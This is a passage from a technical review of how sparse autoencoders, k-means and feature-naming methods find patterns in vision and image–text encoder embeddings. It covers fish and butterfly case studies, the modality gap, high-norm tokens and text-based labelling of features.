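| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 64 | 0.207 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |
| The same, on the Perception Encoder | 128 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.557 | 0.092 |

K-means covered about four of the 151 classes, the plain SAE about 40 and the best variant about 87. K-means had slightly higher purity than either SAE because its clusters were often clean, but they seldom contained most of a class. There were 16,384 clusters, more than 100 per class. A cluster that contains only patches showing people, but just 1% of all such patches, has perfect purity and very low average precision. Fewer, larger clusters might have covered more classes, so the gap is partly due to the number of clusters chosen.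 That number was not the only problem, since the best k-means cluster for "person" responded to roads.

Beattie and colleagues also used labels from a separate part of ADE20K to choose the SAE settings and the layer, and then to pick the best feature for each class out of 16,384. This would be impossible with an unlabelled archive, so the results show that a suitable feature often exists, but not that someone without labels would find it.

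Reconstruction error can be measured without labels, but it was a poor guide for choosing the type of SAE, the layer or the encoder. The plain SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than the TopK Matryoshka version but covered fewer than half as many classes. Activations from later layers and larger encoders were harder to reconstruct, yet their features matched the classes better. In the largest DINOv3 model tested, coverage rose from 0.079 at layer 14 to 0.450 at layer 24, the final layer.

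### The image–text encoder in the same test

The Perception Encoder had the lowest reconstruction error in the table, but its features covered only about 14 classes, compared with 87 for DINOv3. Beattie and colleagues suggest that learning from images alone produces activations that are easier to break down into sparse features than those from contrastive training with captions.

The same procedure worked far worse on the Perception Encoder than on DINOv3, which is a reason for caution when looking for parts of objects with a multimodal encoder. One pair of encoders is not enough to establish that captions caused the difference, because the two also differ in their training images, training methods and patch sizes. The choice of layer may matter even more, since the Perception Encoder is often at its best in the intermediate layers, and Beattie and colleagues compared layers only in DINOv3.

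The test also used individual patches, which contrastive training affects only indirectly, so an encoder could score badly on it and still have embeddings that group whole photographs well. Isolating the effect of captions would require training two otherwise identical encoders on the same images, one with captions and one without, and comparing them at several layers.

### Fish anatomy and butterfly wings

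For a test closer to biology, Beattie and colleagues trained the best SAE variant on DINOv3 activations from 56,300 photographs of fish. They evaluated it on another 4,600 in which experts had outlined ten body parts. Seven of the ten parts had a feature that passed the coverage threshold, and mean average precision was 0.543. They show examples for the head, dorsal fin and eye.

Parts that took up few patches scored worst. The measure partly explains this, because a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of patches that show the part, so these parts start from a lower baseline. Training also contributes, because representing a direction that appears in one patch out of 100,000 barely reduces the total reconstruction error, which gives the SAE little pressure to learn a feature for it. This seriously limits discovery, since biologists are most likely to have already described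 the common structures. Beattie and colleagues suggest addressing this with more data, deliberate sampling of rare cases or new algorithms.

Their third test was on *Heliconius* butterflies. *H. erato* and *H. melpomene* are separate species whose subspecies have evolved to imitate each other so closely that only small details of the wings tell them apart. The researchers trained SAEs on 24,800 images, this time looking for features that differ between the two members of a mimic pair. They took each feature's highest strength anywhere in an image and scored how well it separated the two subspecies:

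$$\text{selectivity}=2\left|\frac{U}{n_1n_2}-\frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of each subspecies, and *U* is the number of pairs, made up of one image from each subspecies, in which the image from the first subspecies has the higher strength. If three *erato* images have strengths of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three *melpomene* images have strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then *erato* is higher in eight of the nine pairs and the selectivity is 0.78. A feature that separates the subspecies perfectly scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.

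A co-author who specialises in these butterflies examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three pairs and found that three, five and four of them, respectively, matched traits that biologists already use for identification. The score works without trait labels and reduces thousands of features to a handful that an expert can check. It also revealed an error in the collection, where the *melpomene* image with the highest strength for one feature was a mislabelled *erato*.

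The 12 matches cover only three traits, one per pair. In the first pair, all the matching features responded to the fringe of the hindwing, in the second to its black bars, and in the third to the position of a red patch on the forewing. The rankings pooled features from several SAEs, so some of the five may be near-copies. The rankings also depended on subspecies labels, and would have placed a feature that responded to a difference in lighting between two sets of photographs just as high. Beattie and colleagues did not rank k-means clusters the same way, so the test does not show that an SAE was necessary.

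Three of the 15 features did not count as matches. Two were too diffuse to interpret with confidence. The third responded to a white patch on the upper forewing of one *erato* subspecies, an area with no well-documented identifying trait for that pair. The patch might be a useful trait that nobody has written down, but the researchers do not claim this, and they present all three experiments as rediscovery tests.

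### Features inside CLIP

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces PatchSAE, an SAE with 49,152 features trained on the second-to-last layer of a CLIP image encoder. It works on every patch, so it shows where in a picture each feature is active. In two very different pictures of hens, a feature for hens picked out the bird in both, while features for yellow things and for netting each responded to only one of the pictures. Another feature responded to the printed word "milk".

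Lim and colleagues also plotted how often and how strongly each feature was active. A large group of features were rare and weak. Many of these responded to images from unrelated categories, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They found more interpretable features among the frequent, strong ones. Rare patterns may therefore be hard to recognise even when the SAE has a feature for them.

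Many features are also active at once. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), a CLIP patch typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a piece of text in the language model GPT-2. Patches near the centre of the image activated the most. The exact count depends on the sparsity penalty, but a person would struggle to read a list of 300 features for one patch.

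Joseph and colleagues then changed the strength of individual features to see how CLIP's output changed. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 shifted the output clearly towards a few words, and one shifted it almost entirely to "dragon". This is evidence that CLIP uses those features. Shi and colleagues point out that a good description in words cannot establish this, because a network may contain a property that has no effect on what it does. Whether the network uses a property matters less for finding patterns in a collection of images, since a property that CLIP does not use could still be real.

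It is also unclear whether image–text embeddings need so many directions. Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, propose CEDAR, which only rotates CLIP's embedding space. The method looks for a rotation after which a few of the 768 coordinates hold most of each embedding. It keeps the *k* coordinates furthest from zero, rotates back and measures the error. SAEs with 6,144 features served as the comparison, and the researchers adjusted every method to leave the same share of the variation unexplained:

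| Method | Active coordinates or features, 25% unexplained | The same, 35% unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Plain SAE | 27.3 | 6.8 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| TopK SAE | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 4.2 | 1.6 |

BatchTopK distributes its active features across a batch of images, so complicated images can have more than simple ones. It needed the fewest active features at both error levels, but CEDAR came close to the ordinary TopK SAE at the higher one. Kubaty and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent entanglement in these embeddings comes from using the wrong axes rather than from having too few dimensions. The 23 people they surveyed also tended to prefer the words CEDAR assigned to images over those from a Matryoshka SAE.

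This fits the point that a rotation alone can make units respond to unrelated things. But, as with PCA, patterns found in few images could easily lie in the unexplained variation, and 768 axes cannot give thousands of rare properties a separate direction each. CEDAR seems a good choice for summarising what is common in a collection, but its success doesn't rule out superposition for less common properties.

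### Unknown concepts and known ones

Several large evaluations of SAEs have been disappointing, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given SAE research a lower priority. One evaluation used 113 classification problems, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used a language model's activations directly. In another, four simpler methods were better than an SAE at detecting 500 concepts. Prompting the model or training it further also worked better than changing SAE features for making it write about a chosen subject. *Position* argues that these evaluations tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task.

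SAEs can be expected to lose at detection because an SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain more information than the activation does and usually contain less. Training a classifier on the original activations is the obvious method when someone already knows what to look for and has examples, but it does not help with listing possibilities that nobody has thought of.

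The main example of success is a study of how many readers clicked on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. Each description served as a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and people rated them more helpful.

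*Position* also explains why an unreliable feature does less harm here. Once a feature has suggested a concept, people or a language model can label the headlines for that concept from scratch and test whether it predicts clicks. This test doesn't use the SAE, so a bad feature leads to a failed hypothesis rather than a false finding. A detector's errors, by contrast, go straight into the result.

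The argument is convincing about false alarms, but it doesn't address patterns that the SAE misses, which the fish results suggest will often be the rare ones. The check is also much easier for headlines than for images. Almost anyone can tell whether a headline is about a protest, but labelling the markings on a mimic butterfly takes a specialist, and a trait without a name must be defined before anyone can label it. Most of the evidence in *Position* comes from language models. *Position* also leaves open the possibility that SAEs may become competitive on known concepts, where some newer results are more favourable.

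### How interpretable the features are

People need to understand the candidates to judge them. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how understandable they are in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using three types of SAE, each trained on three encoders and three sets of images. One of the encoders, SigLIP, was trained on images and text.

They adapted a test developed for language models. First, a captioning model describes each square of a 4 × 4 grid laid over an image. A language model then receives the captions for five images that strongly activate a feature, and the feature's strength in each square, and guesses what the feature responds to. Using only that guess and the captions of ten new images, it predicts the feature's strength in every square. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, so it is near 0 if the guess is useless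 and 1 if the predictions are perfect.

All 27 combinations rebuilt the encoder's activations well, explaining between 89% and 99% of the variation, but their average interpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Other popular measures, such as the similarity of the images that activate a feature, did not correlate with this score or, in most cases, with each other, so an analyst cannot rely on any one of them to choose the most interpretable SAE.

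The low scores need qualifying because two of the three types of SAE were not very sparse. About half of all features were active at a time in the plain SAEs and about a fifth in the TopK versions, compared with 0.4% in Beattie and colleagues' best SAE on ADE20K. It is not surprising that descriptions with so many active features were hard to interpret. The third type activated fewer than 1% of its features and scored between 0.28 and 0.43. SigLIP scored higher than the encoder from the DINO family with the plain SAEs and lower with the sparsest ones, which is another reason not to generalise from the poor result for the Perception Encoder.

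Chiaburu and colleagues also asked 16 people to do the language model's task for two features, one for branches and one for water. The scores for people and for the model had a correlation of 0.62 across 14 images, but with so few images the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score in one configuration fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the language model was using the captions. High scores do not prove that a feature reflects anything the encoder learned, because SAEs can do well on such tests even with untrained networks. SAE features can also change from one training run to the next. A later section covers both problems.

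A low score is also ambiguous, because it may come from a poor caption. If the caption omits the spacing of bars on a wing, the language model cannot link a feature to it, although a biologist looking at the images might see it immediately. Discarding every low-scoring feature would remove a lot of noise, but also patterns that nobody has words for.

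## How the encoder's geometry shapes the clusters

K-means and SAEs both depend on where the encoder places its activations. Some of the largest differences in position have little to do with what an image shows or a text describes. One separates images from texts, and another separates a few patches of plain background from all other patches.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the modality gap its name. They took 5,000 photographs with captions and measured the distance between the centroid of the image embeddings and the centroid of the text embeddings:

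$$\text{gap}=\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\right\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image *i* and $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The gap in CLIP was 0.82, where the maximum possible is 2. Encoders for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences also had gaps.

A small example shows the effect on clustering. Suppose that embeddings differ along only two axes. Cats are at +0.2 on the first axis and dogs at −0.2. Images are at +0.4 on the second and texts at −0.4, which makes the gap 0.8, close to CLIP's. With two clusters, k-means can split these four points in two sensible ways:

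| Split | Centroids | Squared error per point |
|---|---|---|
| Images and texts | (0, 0.4) and (0, −0.4) | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Cats and dogs | (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0) | 0.4² = 0.16 |

K-means minimises this error, so it separates images from texts and puts cats and dogs together. It would separate cats from dogs only if the gap were smaller than 0.4. Asking for four clusters doesn't help much, because cat images, dog images, cat texts and dog texts each get their own cluster, and no cluster contains both the images and the texts of cats.

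In the same example, a caption search ranks the right caption first, because the cat image is closer to the cat text (a distance of 0.80) than to the dog text (0.89).

Contrastive training would not close the gap here either. Suppose all four points have a third coordinate of 0.89, which gives them length 1. The cat image then has a cosine similarity of 0.68 to the cat text and 0.60 to the dog text. Closing the gap would raise these to 1.00 and 0.92. The loss would stay the same, because it depends only on the difference between the two similarities, which is 0.08 in both cases.

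The gap between modalities has little effect on clustering images alone, because all the images have the same offset. It matters when a collection mixes kinds of data, such as medical scans and the doctors' reports on them.

### Rival explanations

Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to the cone effect, in which a neural network's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, even before training. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two different inputs was 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder, 0.51 for its text encoder, and 0.99 for an image network with random weights. Each of 25 random initializations produced a different cone, so CLIP's two encoders begin training with their embeddings in different cones.

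To test how much initialization matters, CLIP was trained from scratch in two ways. With the usual initialization, the gap between image and text embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When the text embeddings were first rotated onto the image embeddings, the gap started at only 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. Training alone thus produced a gap 57% as large as the usual one.

Mismatched pairs, in which an image is closer to another image's caption than to its own, may cause the gap between image and text embeddings. In a simulation with six pairs, the contrastive loss favoured a gap at low temperatures when two of the pairs were mismatched, but not when all six matched. With real data, training CLIP further at a higher temperature, 0.1 or 1, greatly reduced the gap or closed it.

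A gap can also form without mismatched pairs. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, paired each of 2,048 images with itself and removed the initial gap. After training had brought the loss to zero, a linear classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder an embedding came from. The distance between the two encoders' centroids was only 0.06, so this distance, the usual measure of the gap, can be small even when the embeddings are completely separated.

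In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) concluded that unequal information in images and captions is the main cause of the gap. Captions leave out so much of a photograph that the image encoder cannot predict which details they will mention. The researchers based their conclusion on experiments with real captions and with pictures of digits that varied in properties such as thickness and colour. For the digits, they changed how many of these properties the captions named while keeping the pictures the same. Fahim and colleagues' identical images had no imbalance and separated anyway, but only by a very small distance, so unequal information could still account for most of the gap's size.

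A proof by Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, seems to show that neither the loss nor the cone effect causes the modality gap. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible encoders, the lowest possible loss has no gap, even if each kind of data stays within a cone. They argue that the cause is dimension collapse, in which images and texts each spread over only some of the available dimensions, and not the same ones. This is compatible with Fahim and colleagues' result, because the proof describes the best solution in an unlimited batch, whereas a real network training on batches of 64 can reach almost zero loss without reaching that solution.

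Subtracting the gap between image and caption embeddings would lose nothing if the gap were only left over from random initialisation. But if it arises because images contain information that captions lack, subtracting it may remove some of that information.

### How much the gap harms clustering

Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, argue that the gap barely affects retrieval but does serious damage to clustering. They calculate how far the embeddings of a class lie, on average, from the centroid that its images and texts share:

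$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lVert z_s^{m}-\mu_s^{\delta}\rVert^2\big]\approx\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lVert z_s^{m}-\mu_s^{0}\rVert^2\big]+\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Here $z_s^m$ is the embedding of class *s* in one kind of data, *m*. The centroid of the class is $\mu_s^0$ without a gap and $\mu_s^\delta$ with one, and δ is the displacement that the gap causes. The gap therefore adds the same amount of scatter to every class, assuming that δ is the same for all of them and at right angles to the directions that distinguish them. In the example, cats have no scatter of their own and δ has length 0.4, which gives the 0.16 in the table. The printed derivation shifts images and texts in the same direction, which would not open a gap, but shifting them in opposite directions leads to the same formula.

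The researchers tested four datasets. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, which they paired with the class names. AV-MNIST combines written digits, spoken digits and text labels. MSCOCO has photographs with captions, and MSR-VTT has video clips with sound and captions. They compared CLIP's usual training with two alternatives, one that fixes the temperature and one that adds a new loss. The new loss pulls the members of each pair towards the same point and spreads the centroids of different pairs apart. The V-measure is a form of normalised mutual information, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the results for usual training, fixed temperature and the new loss, in that order:

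| Dataset | Gap | V-measure | Right result first, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 / 0.14 / 0.09 | 67.0 / 67.6 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 82.1 / 82.4 |
| AV-MNIST | 0.20 / 0.24 / 0.09 | 77.6 / 73.8 / 82.7 | 87.1 / 84.1 / 88.7 |
| MSCOCO | 0.47 / 0.12 / 0.03 | 13.0 / 13.0 / 23.6 | 74.6 / 73.2 / 70.3 |
| MSR-VTT | 0.29 / 0.19 / 0.07 | 23.3 / 31.3 / 32.1 | 34.2 / 34.8 / 32.8 |

The new loss gave the best clusters on all four datasets, while retrieval scores rose or fell by less than five points. The size of the modality gap does not reliably predict cluster quality. On MSCOCO, fixing the temperature removed three quarters of the gap but did not change the V-measure, so the later improvement may have come from spreading the centroids apart. On CIFAR-10, closing nearly the whole gap gained less than one point.

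Grassucci and colleagues provide stronger support for the argument with a more direct test. They shifted matching pairs of finished MSR-VTT embeddings together until the gap was zero. This raised the V-measure by 17.5 points and left retrieval almost unchanged. When they classified the videos, sounds and texts separately, accuracy hardly depended on the gap. This fits the example, in which the gap harms only a mixed collection.

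### Features that respond to one kind of data

An SAE could in principle avoid the problem by learning one feature for cats that is active for both pictures and texts. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that SAEs seldom do this. They trained SAEs on embeddings of MSCOCO photographs and captions from four models, including CLIP and SigLIP, and gave each feature a modality score:

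$$\text{modality score}=\frac{\bar f_{\text{image}}}{\bar f_{\text{image}}+\bar f_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\bar f$ is the feature's average strength on images or on texts. The score is 1 for a feature that responds only to images and 0 for one that responds only to texts. In all four models most features were near one extreme or the other, and those features accounted for almost all of the total strength.

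Many sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that are active mainly for images or mainly for texts have directions that hardly distinguish the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the step in which an SAE keeps only the strongest features. Suppose a cat feature reaches 0.52 on pictures of cats and 0.48 on texts about cats, and the cut-off is 0.50. The feature will be active only for the pictures, although its direction matches the texts almost as well. An SAE can therefore make images and texts look more separate than they are.

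In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) changed SAE training to recover features shared by images and texts. They assume a shared concept has the same average squared strength in both, and they add a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar feature strengths. In artificial data with known features, their method recovered shared concepts better than a standard SAE and did not produce any when none existed.

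Dhimoïla and colleagues then applied the method to six real encoders. Most features now responded to both images and texts, but a few very strong ones responded to only one modality and worked much like a constant label for it. Removing all the single-modality features merged the two groups of embeddings, which moving the centroids together had not done. The researchers report that the removal did not harm performance. Their measure of lost retrieval supports this for five of the encoders, where it was at most 0.021, but it was 0.125 for one of the two CLIP models.

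The method works best if a shared concept has one direction. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, present evidence that it usually has two, one for images and one for captions. They trained one SAE on images and another on captions. For each of 65 kinds of object, they then found the feature in each SAE that best identified it. The average cosine distance between the two features' directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Features from separate SAEs trained on the same kind of data were closer together, so variation between training runs does not explain the whole difference.

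If cats have one direction in image embeddings and another in text embeddings, an SAE with enough room will learn two cat features, because that reproduces the embeddings most accurately. Lee and colleagues prove for a simplified case that a strong enough reward for agreement replaces both with a single direction halfway between them. The single direction fails to reconstruct a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared strength, where ρ is the cosine similarity of the original directions. This share is a quarter when they are 60 degrees apart.

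They prefer to keep the two SAEs separate and pair features that tend to be active for matching images and captions. When they searched for captions by comparing feature strengths, the right caption came first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a single standard SAE and 4.7% for the version with Dhimoïla and colleagues' reward. Dhimoïla and colleagues had tested retrieval with rebuilt embeddings instead, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other.

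Lee and colleagues also prove that if there is any modality gap, at least one concept must have different directions for images and text. They assume that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. If a photograph shows a fence that the caption leaves out, the two embeddings can differ even though every shared concept has a single direction, so the proof does not rule out Dhimoïla and colleagues' explanation. The measured angles are stronger evidence. They suggest that single-modality features explain only part of the mismatch, and that the rest comes from shared concepts whose image and text directions are only roughly aligned.

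### What the corrections discard

Deleting the dimensions in which images and texts differ most is a simple way to correct for the gap between them, but it hurts performance. Schrodi and colleagues found that most dimensions of a CLIP embedding have similar averages for images and texts, but a few differ enormously. Two of these outlier dimensions are enough to tell every image from every text. When they set the outliers to zero one after another, the gap gradually closed, but performance dropped sharply and recovered only in part.

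Outlier dimensions can also affect clustering when a collection contains only images. Schrodi and colleagues found that these dimensions vary a great deal within one modality and hardly at all within the other. K-means uses squared distances, which add up over dimensions, so a dimension that varies strongly among images can determine where k-means divides them, whatever it represents.

The available corrections compare as follows:

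| Correction | Effect on the gap | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster images and texts separately | Avoids it | Joint clusters, so someone has to match the groups afterwards |
| Subtract the centroid of each kind of data | Makes the centroids coincide but does not merge the groups | Any real difference in average content between the images and the texts |
| Delete outlier dimensions | Reduces it | Whatever else those dimensions represent |
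| Remove single-modality features | Nearly closes it | Content found only in images or only in texts, plus whatever the SAE fails to rebuild |
| Pair the features of two SAEs | Leaves it in place | Whatever the SAEs fail to rebuild, and links other than one-to-one pairs |
| Project onto the dimensions that images and texts share | Closes it in Yi and colleagues' theory | Variation in all other dimensions |
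| Retrain with Grassucci and colleagues' loss | Nearly closes it | The original embeddings, and some retrieval accuracy on MSCOCO |

Subtracting centroids would completely fix the cats and dogs example, but real image and text embeddings also differ in which classes are close together. Schrodi and colleagues took the average embedding of each class in several sets of photographs and ranked the other classes by their closeness to it, once with images and once with texts. In most of their tests, about half of all pairs of classes were in the opposite order in the two rankings, as expected if the rankings were unrelated. Subtracting centroids cannot fix this because it shifts all the image embeddings by the same amount.

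Removing single-modality features merges the groups much better, but it risks deleting the unlabelled patterns an analyst is looking for. If no caption mentions a marking, its feature would respond only to images, and the filter would delete it along with the gap. Retrieval would not detect this loss, because it tests only what images and captions have in common. Some of the image-only features that Dhimoïla and colleagues inspected responded to signs of bad cropping, which few analysts would want to keep, but the filter cannot distinguish these features from useful ones. Their SAEs also left 11% to 26% of the variation in the embeddings unexplained before any features were removed.

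For finding patterns in photographs, clustering the images alone is usually safer. Subtracting their centroid is still worthwhile with cosine similarity because it counteracts the cone effect. In the example, this changes the similarity of the cat and dog images from 0.92 to −1.

### Background patches with oversized activations

Clustering patches poses another problem, even without any texts. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of patches in a large DINOv2 model had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. DINOv2 is a predecessor of the DINOv3 encoder that Beattie and colleagues used. These high-norm tokens appeared mainly in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, had them as well. In DINOv2, they emerged around layer 15 of 40 and about a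 third of the way through training, and only in the three largest model sizes.

To find out what these activations contain, the researchers trained simple linear models on the activations of single patches:

| Task | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the patch in the image | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Rebuilding the patch's pixels | error of 18.4 | error of 25.2 |
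| Identifying the aircraft variant | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| Identifying the car model | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

In a picture of an aircraft, the representation of a high-norm patch of empty sky contains little information about the sky and a lot about the aircraft. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store information about the whole image.

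If a patch's token holds information about the rest of the image, clusters can form that match nothing visible in the patches themselves. A vector ten times as long can add a hundred times as much to the squared error, so k-means is likely to give high-norm tokens their own clusters. Normalising removes the difference in length but keeps the information about the rest of the image. Identical-looking patches of blue sky could then fall into different clusters depending on the type of aircraft in the image.

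Darcet and colleagues trained the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the analyst discards at the end. This eliminated the high-norm tokens in all three types of model they tried. With DINOv2, registers also improved a method that finds objects by comparing patches, raising its success rate on one set of photographs from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, so removing the artefact from an image–text encoder does not guarantee better groups.

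Retraining is not always necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons and reports that adding registers to an already trained model works about as well as training with them.

An analyst can instead leave out the high-norm patches. This loses a little background and requires a sensible cut-off. Darcet and colleagues chose theirs after plotting the activation norms, which formed two distinct groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of activations with the highest norms in each model as outliers. A fixed percentage makes models easier to compare, but it will find outliers even in a model whose activations all have similar norms.

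Registers may not carry exactly the same information as the high-norm patches they replace. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that features from registers corresponded more closely to high-level visual concepts, while features from high-norm patches more often reflected structure or texture. Discarding the registers could therefore lose information about the whole image worth clustering separately.

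## Putting names to clusters and features

Clustering algorithms and SAEs return numbered groups and directions, and somebody has to work out what each one stands for, if anything. Nobody can study 16,384 features closely, so researchers use shortcuts, from glancing at a few images to having a language model write a description. Any of these shortcuts can produce a plausible name that doesn't fit the pattern.

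### Looking at the strongest examples

The simplest technique, used in the earlier examples, is to look at the 10 or 20 images where a feature is strongest, or at a sample from a cluster, and describe what they have in common.

The strongest examples can mislead because they are extremes. A feature that peaks on close-ups of wet fur might also respond, more weakly, to wet leaves and wet tarmac, and the top 20 images would never reveal it. A map of where the feature is active can expose a shared watermark, but not a property of the whole image, such as the type of camera. (BiLRP, which a later section covers, maps the regions that make two images similar.)

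Features often have no clear pattern to name. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on a large CLIP model and measured how similar the 20 images that most strongly activated each of 17,455 features were to one another. Most features scored low. As in Lim and colleagues' SAE, strong features were easier to interpret. The more strongly a feature activated on its top images, the more alike those images tended to be (a correlation of 0.75).

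An older technique, feature visualisation, creates an image instead of searching a collection for one. A computer starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the unit's response. The resulting image can show things the collection doesn't contain, but a person still has to interpret it, and it may show only one of the things that activate the unit. OpenAI used both techniques in its 2021 study of CLIP and could readily interpret most of the units it examined. CLIP's finance unit, for example, responds to both piggy banks and the printed string "$$$". The researchers confirmed this by using the string to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, which is stronger evidence for the unit's name than pictures alone.

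### Matching a direction to the nearest text

In CLIP's shared space, a computer can name a direction by finding the text that points most nearly the same way. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings and named its features from a list of the 20,000 most frequent English words:

$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_{w\in W}\ \cos(v_j,\,t_w)$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction of feature *j*, $t_w$ is the text embedding of the word *w*, and *W* is the list. The formula also works for a cluster if its centroid replaces $v_j$. Domino, a method in the next section, describes groups of classifier errors in a similar way.

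Contrastive training gives some reason to expect a good match. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model where only the text embeddings can move, training pulls each text towards the average of the images it accompanies. The caption "dog" accompanies pictures of many breeds, so a direction that many of those pictures share should lie near the word "dog". The 60-degree angles that Lee and colleagues measured between image and text directions suggest that real embeddings match less neatly.

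Rao and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated each feature in a sample, and asked whether the images had something in common and whether the feature's name fitted them. The SAE's features scored better on both questions than CLIP's individual units, which were named using an earlier method. Features that were highly similar to their names were the most consistent, while many with low similarity had no clear theme. Some were consistent but had the wrong name.

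SpLiCE also uses a fixed list of concepts but does not use features. It rebuilds each image's embedding as a sum of a few text directions, which gives a short list of words for each image. This makes a collection easy to search by word, but a pattern can appear only as a combination of words from the fixed list.

TEXTSPAN names the parts of the encoder that produce the embedding. An attention head is a part of a layer that gathers information from selected patches, and CLIP's image embedding is largely a sum of contributions from the heads in its last four layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, recorded each head's contribution for many images and compared these vectors with 3,498 sentences that ChatGPT had written. TEXTSPAN repeats two steps:

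1. Find the sentence along whose direction the head's contributions vary most, and add it to the head's description.
2. Remove that direction from the contributions and from all the remaining sentences.

This method resembles PCA, except that every direction has to come from a sentence. Some heads specialised. One head's first five sentences included "An isosceles triangle" and "A sphere", while another's all named places, such as the Arizona desert and Seoul. When each head's output was limited to the directions of 60 sentences and everything else was replaced by its average, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%, so the sentences captured most of the information CLIP needs for that task.

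The names also led to a successful prediction. In a test set of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, CLIP often classifies the bird by its background. When Gandelsman and colleagues neutralised the heads they had labelled as responding to location, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 48% to 73%. But a label for a whole head is a person's summary of a varied list of sentences. The top sentences for the head they called "counting" included "Image with six subjects" and "An image of the number 3", which could mean a printed numeral.

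### Patterns without a word

The nearest text always exists. The formula returns a word for a meaningful feature, for a meaningless one and for a pattern that no word describes. Rao and colleagues demonstrated the last case by editing their list:

| What the images show | Original name | After adding finer names | After removing the original name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch bridges | bridge | arch bridge | prague |
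| Suspension bridges | bridge | suspension bridge | lisbon |
| Christmas trees | tree | christmas tree | ornaments |
| Trees in fields | tree | tree in field | branches |

The features were the same throughout, but when "bridge" is missing from the list of names, one of them looks like a discovery about Prague. The mistake is hard to notice because Prague does have a famous arch bridge, so an analyst might accept the name after seeing a few pictures. Adding finer names solves the problem only for someone who already knows the distinction, since biologists cannot list a wing marking they have never noticed.

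The longer the word list, the more likely it is that some word will match a direction by chance. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and one unrelated word is typically about 0.04 in absolute value. If the words' directions were random too, the best match among 20,000 words would reach about 0.18. Real word embeddings are not spread out at random, so an analyst should measure the null baseline by using the same list to name random directions.

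A poor match can also come from examining too coarse a unit, because its output may be too mixed to match even an ordinary name. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, described parts of another CLIP model as weighted sums of common words. For a unit whose strongest images showed internet routers, the leading words were "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond". When they used only the part of the unit's output that passed through one attention head, the leading word was "routers".

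### Describing how two sets differ

A language model can write a description of a cluster instead of choosing one from a list. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced VisDiff, which takes two sets of images and returns a ranked list of phrases that are more true of the first set than the second. To name a cluster, an analyst can compare it with the rest of the collection, or with a neighbouring cluster to get a more specific description.

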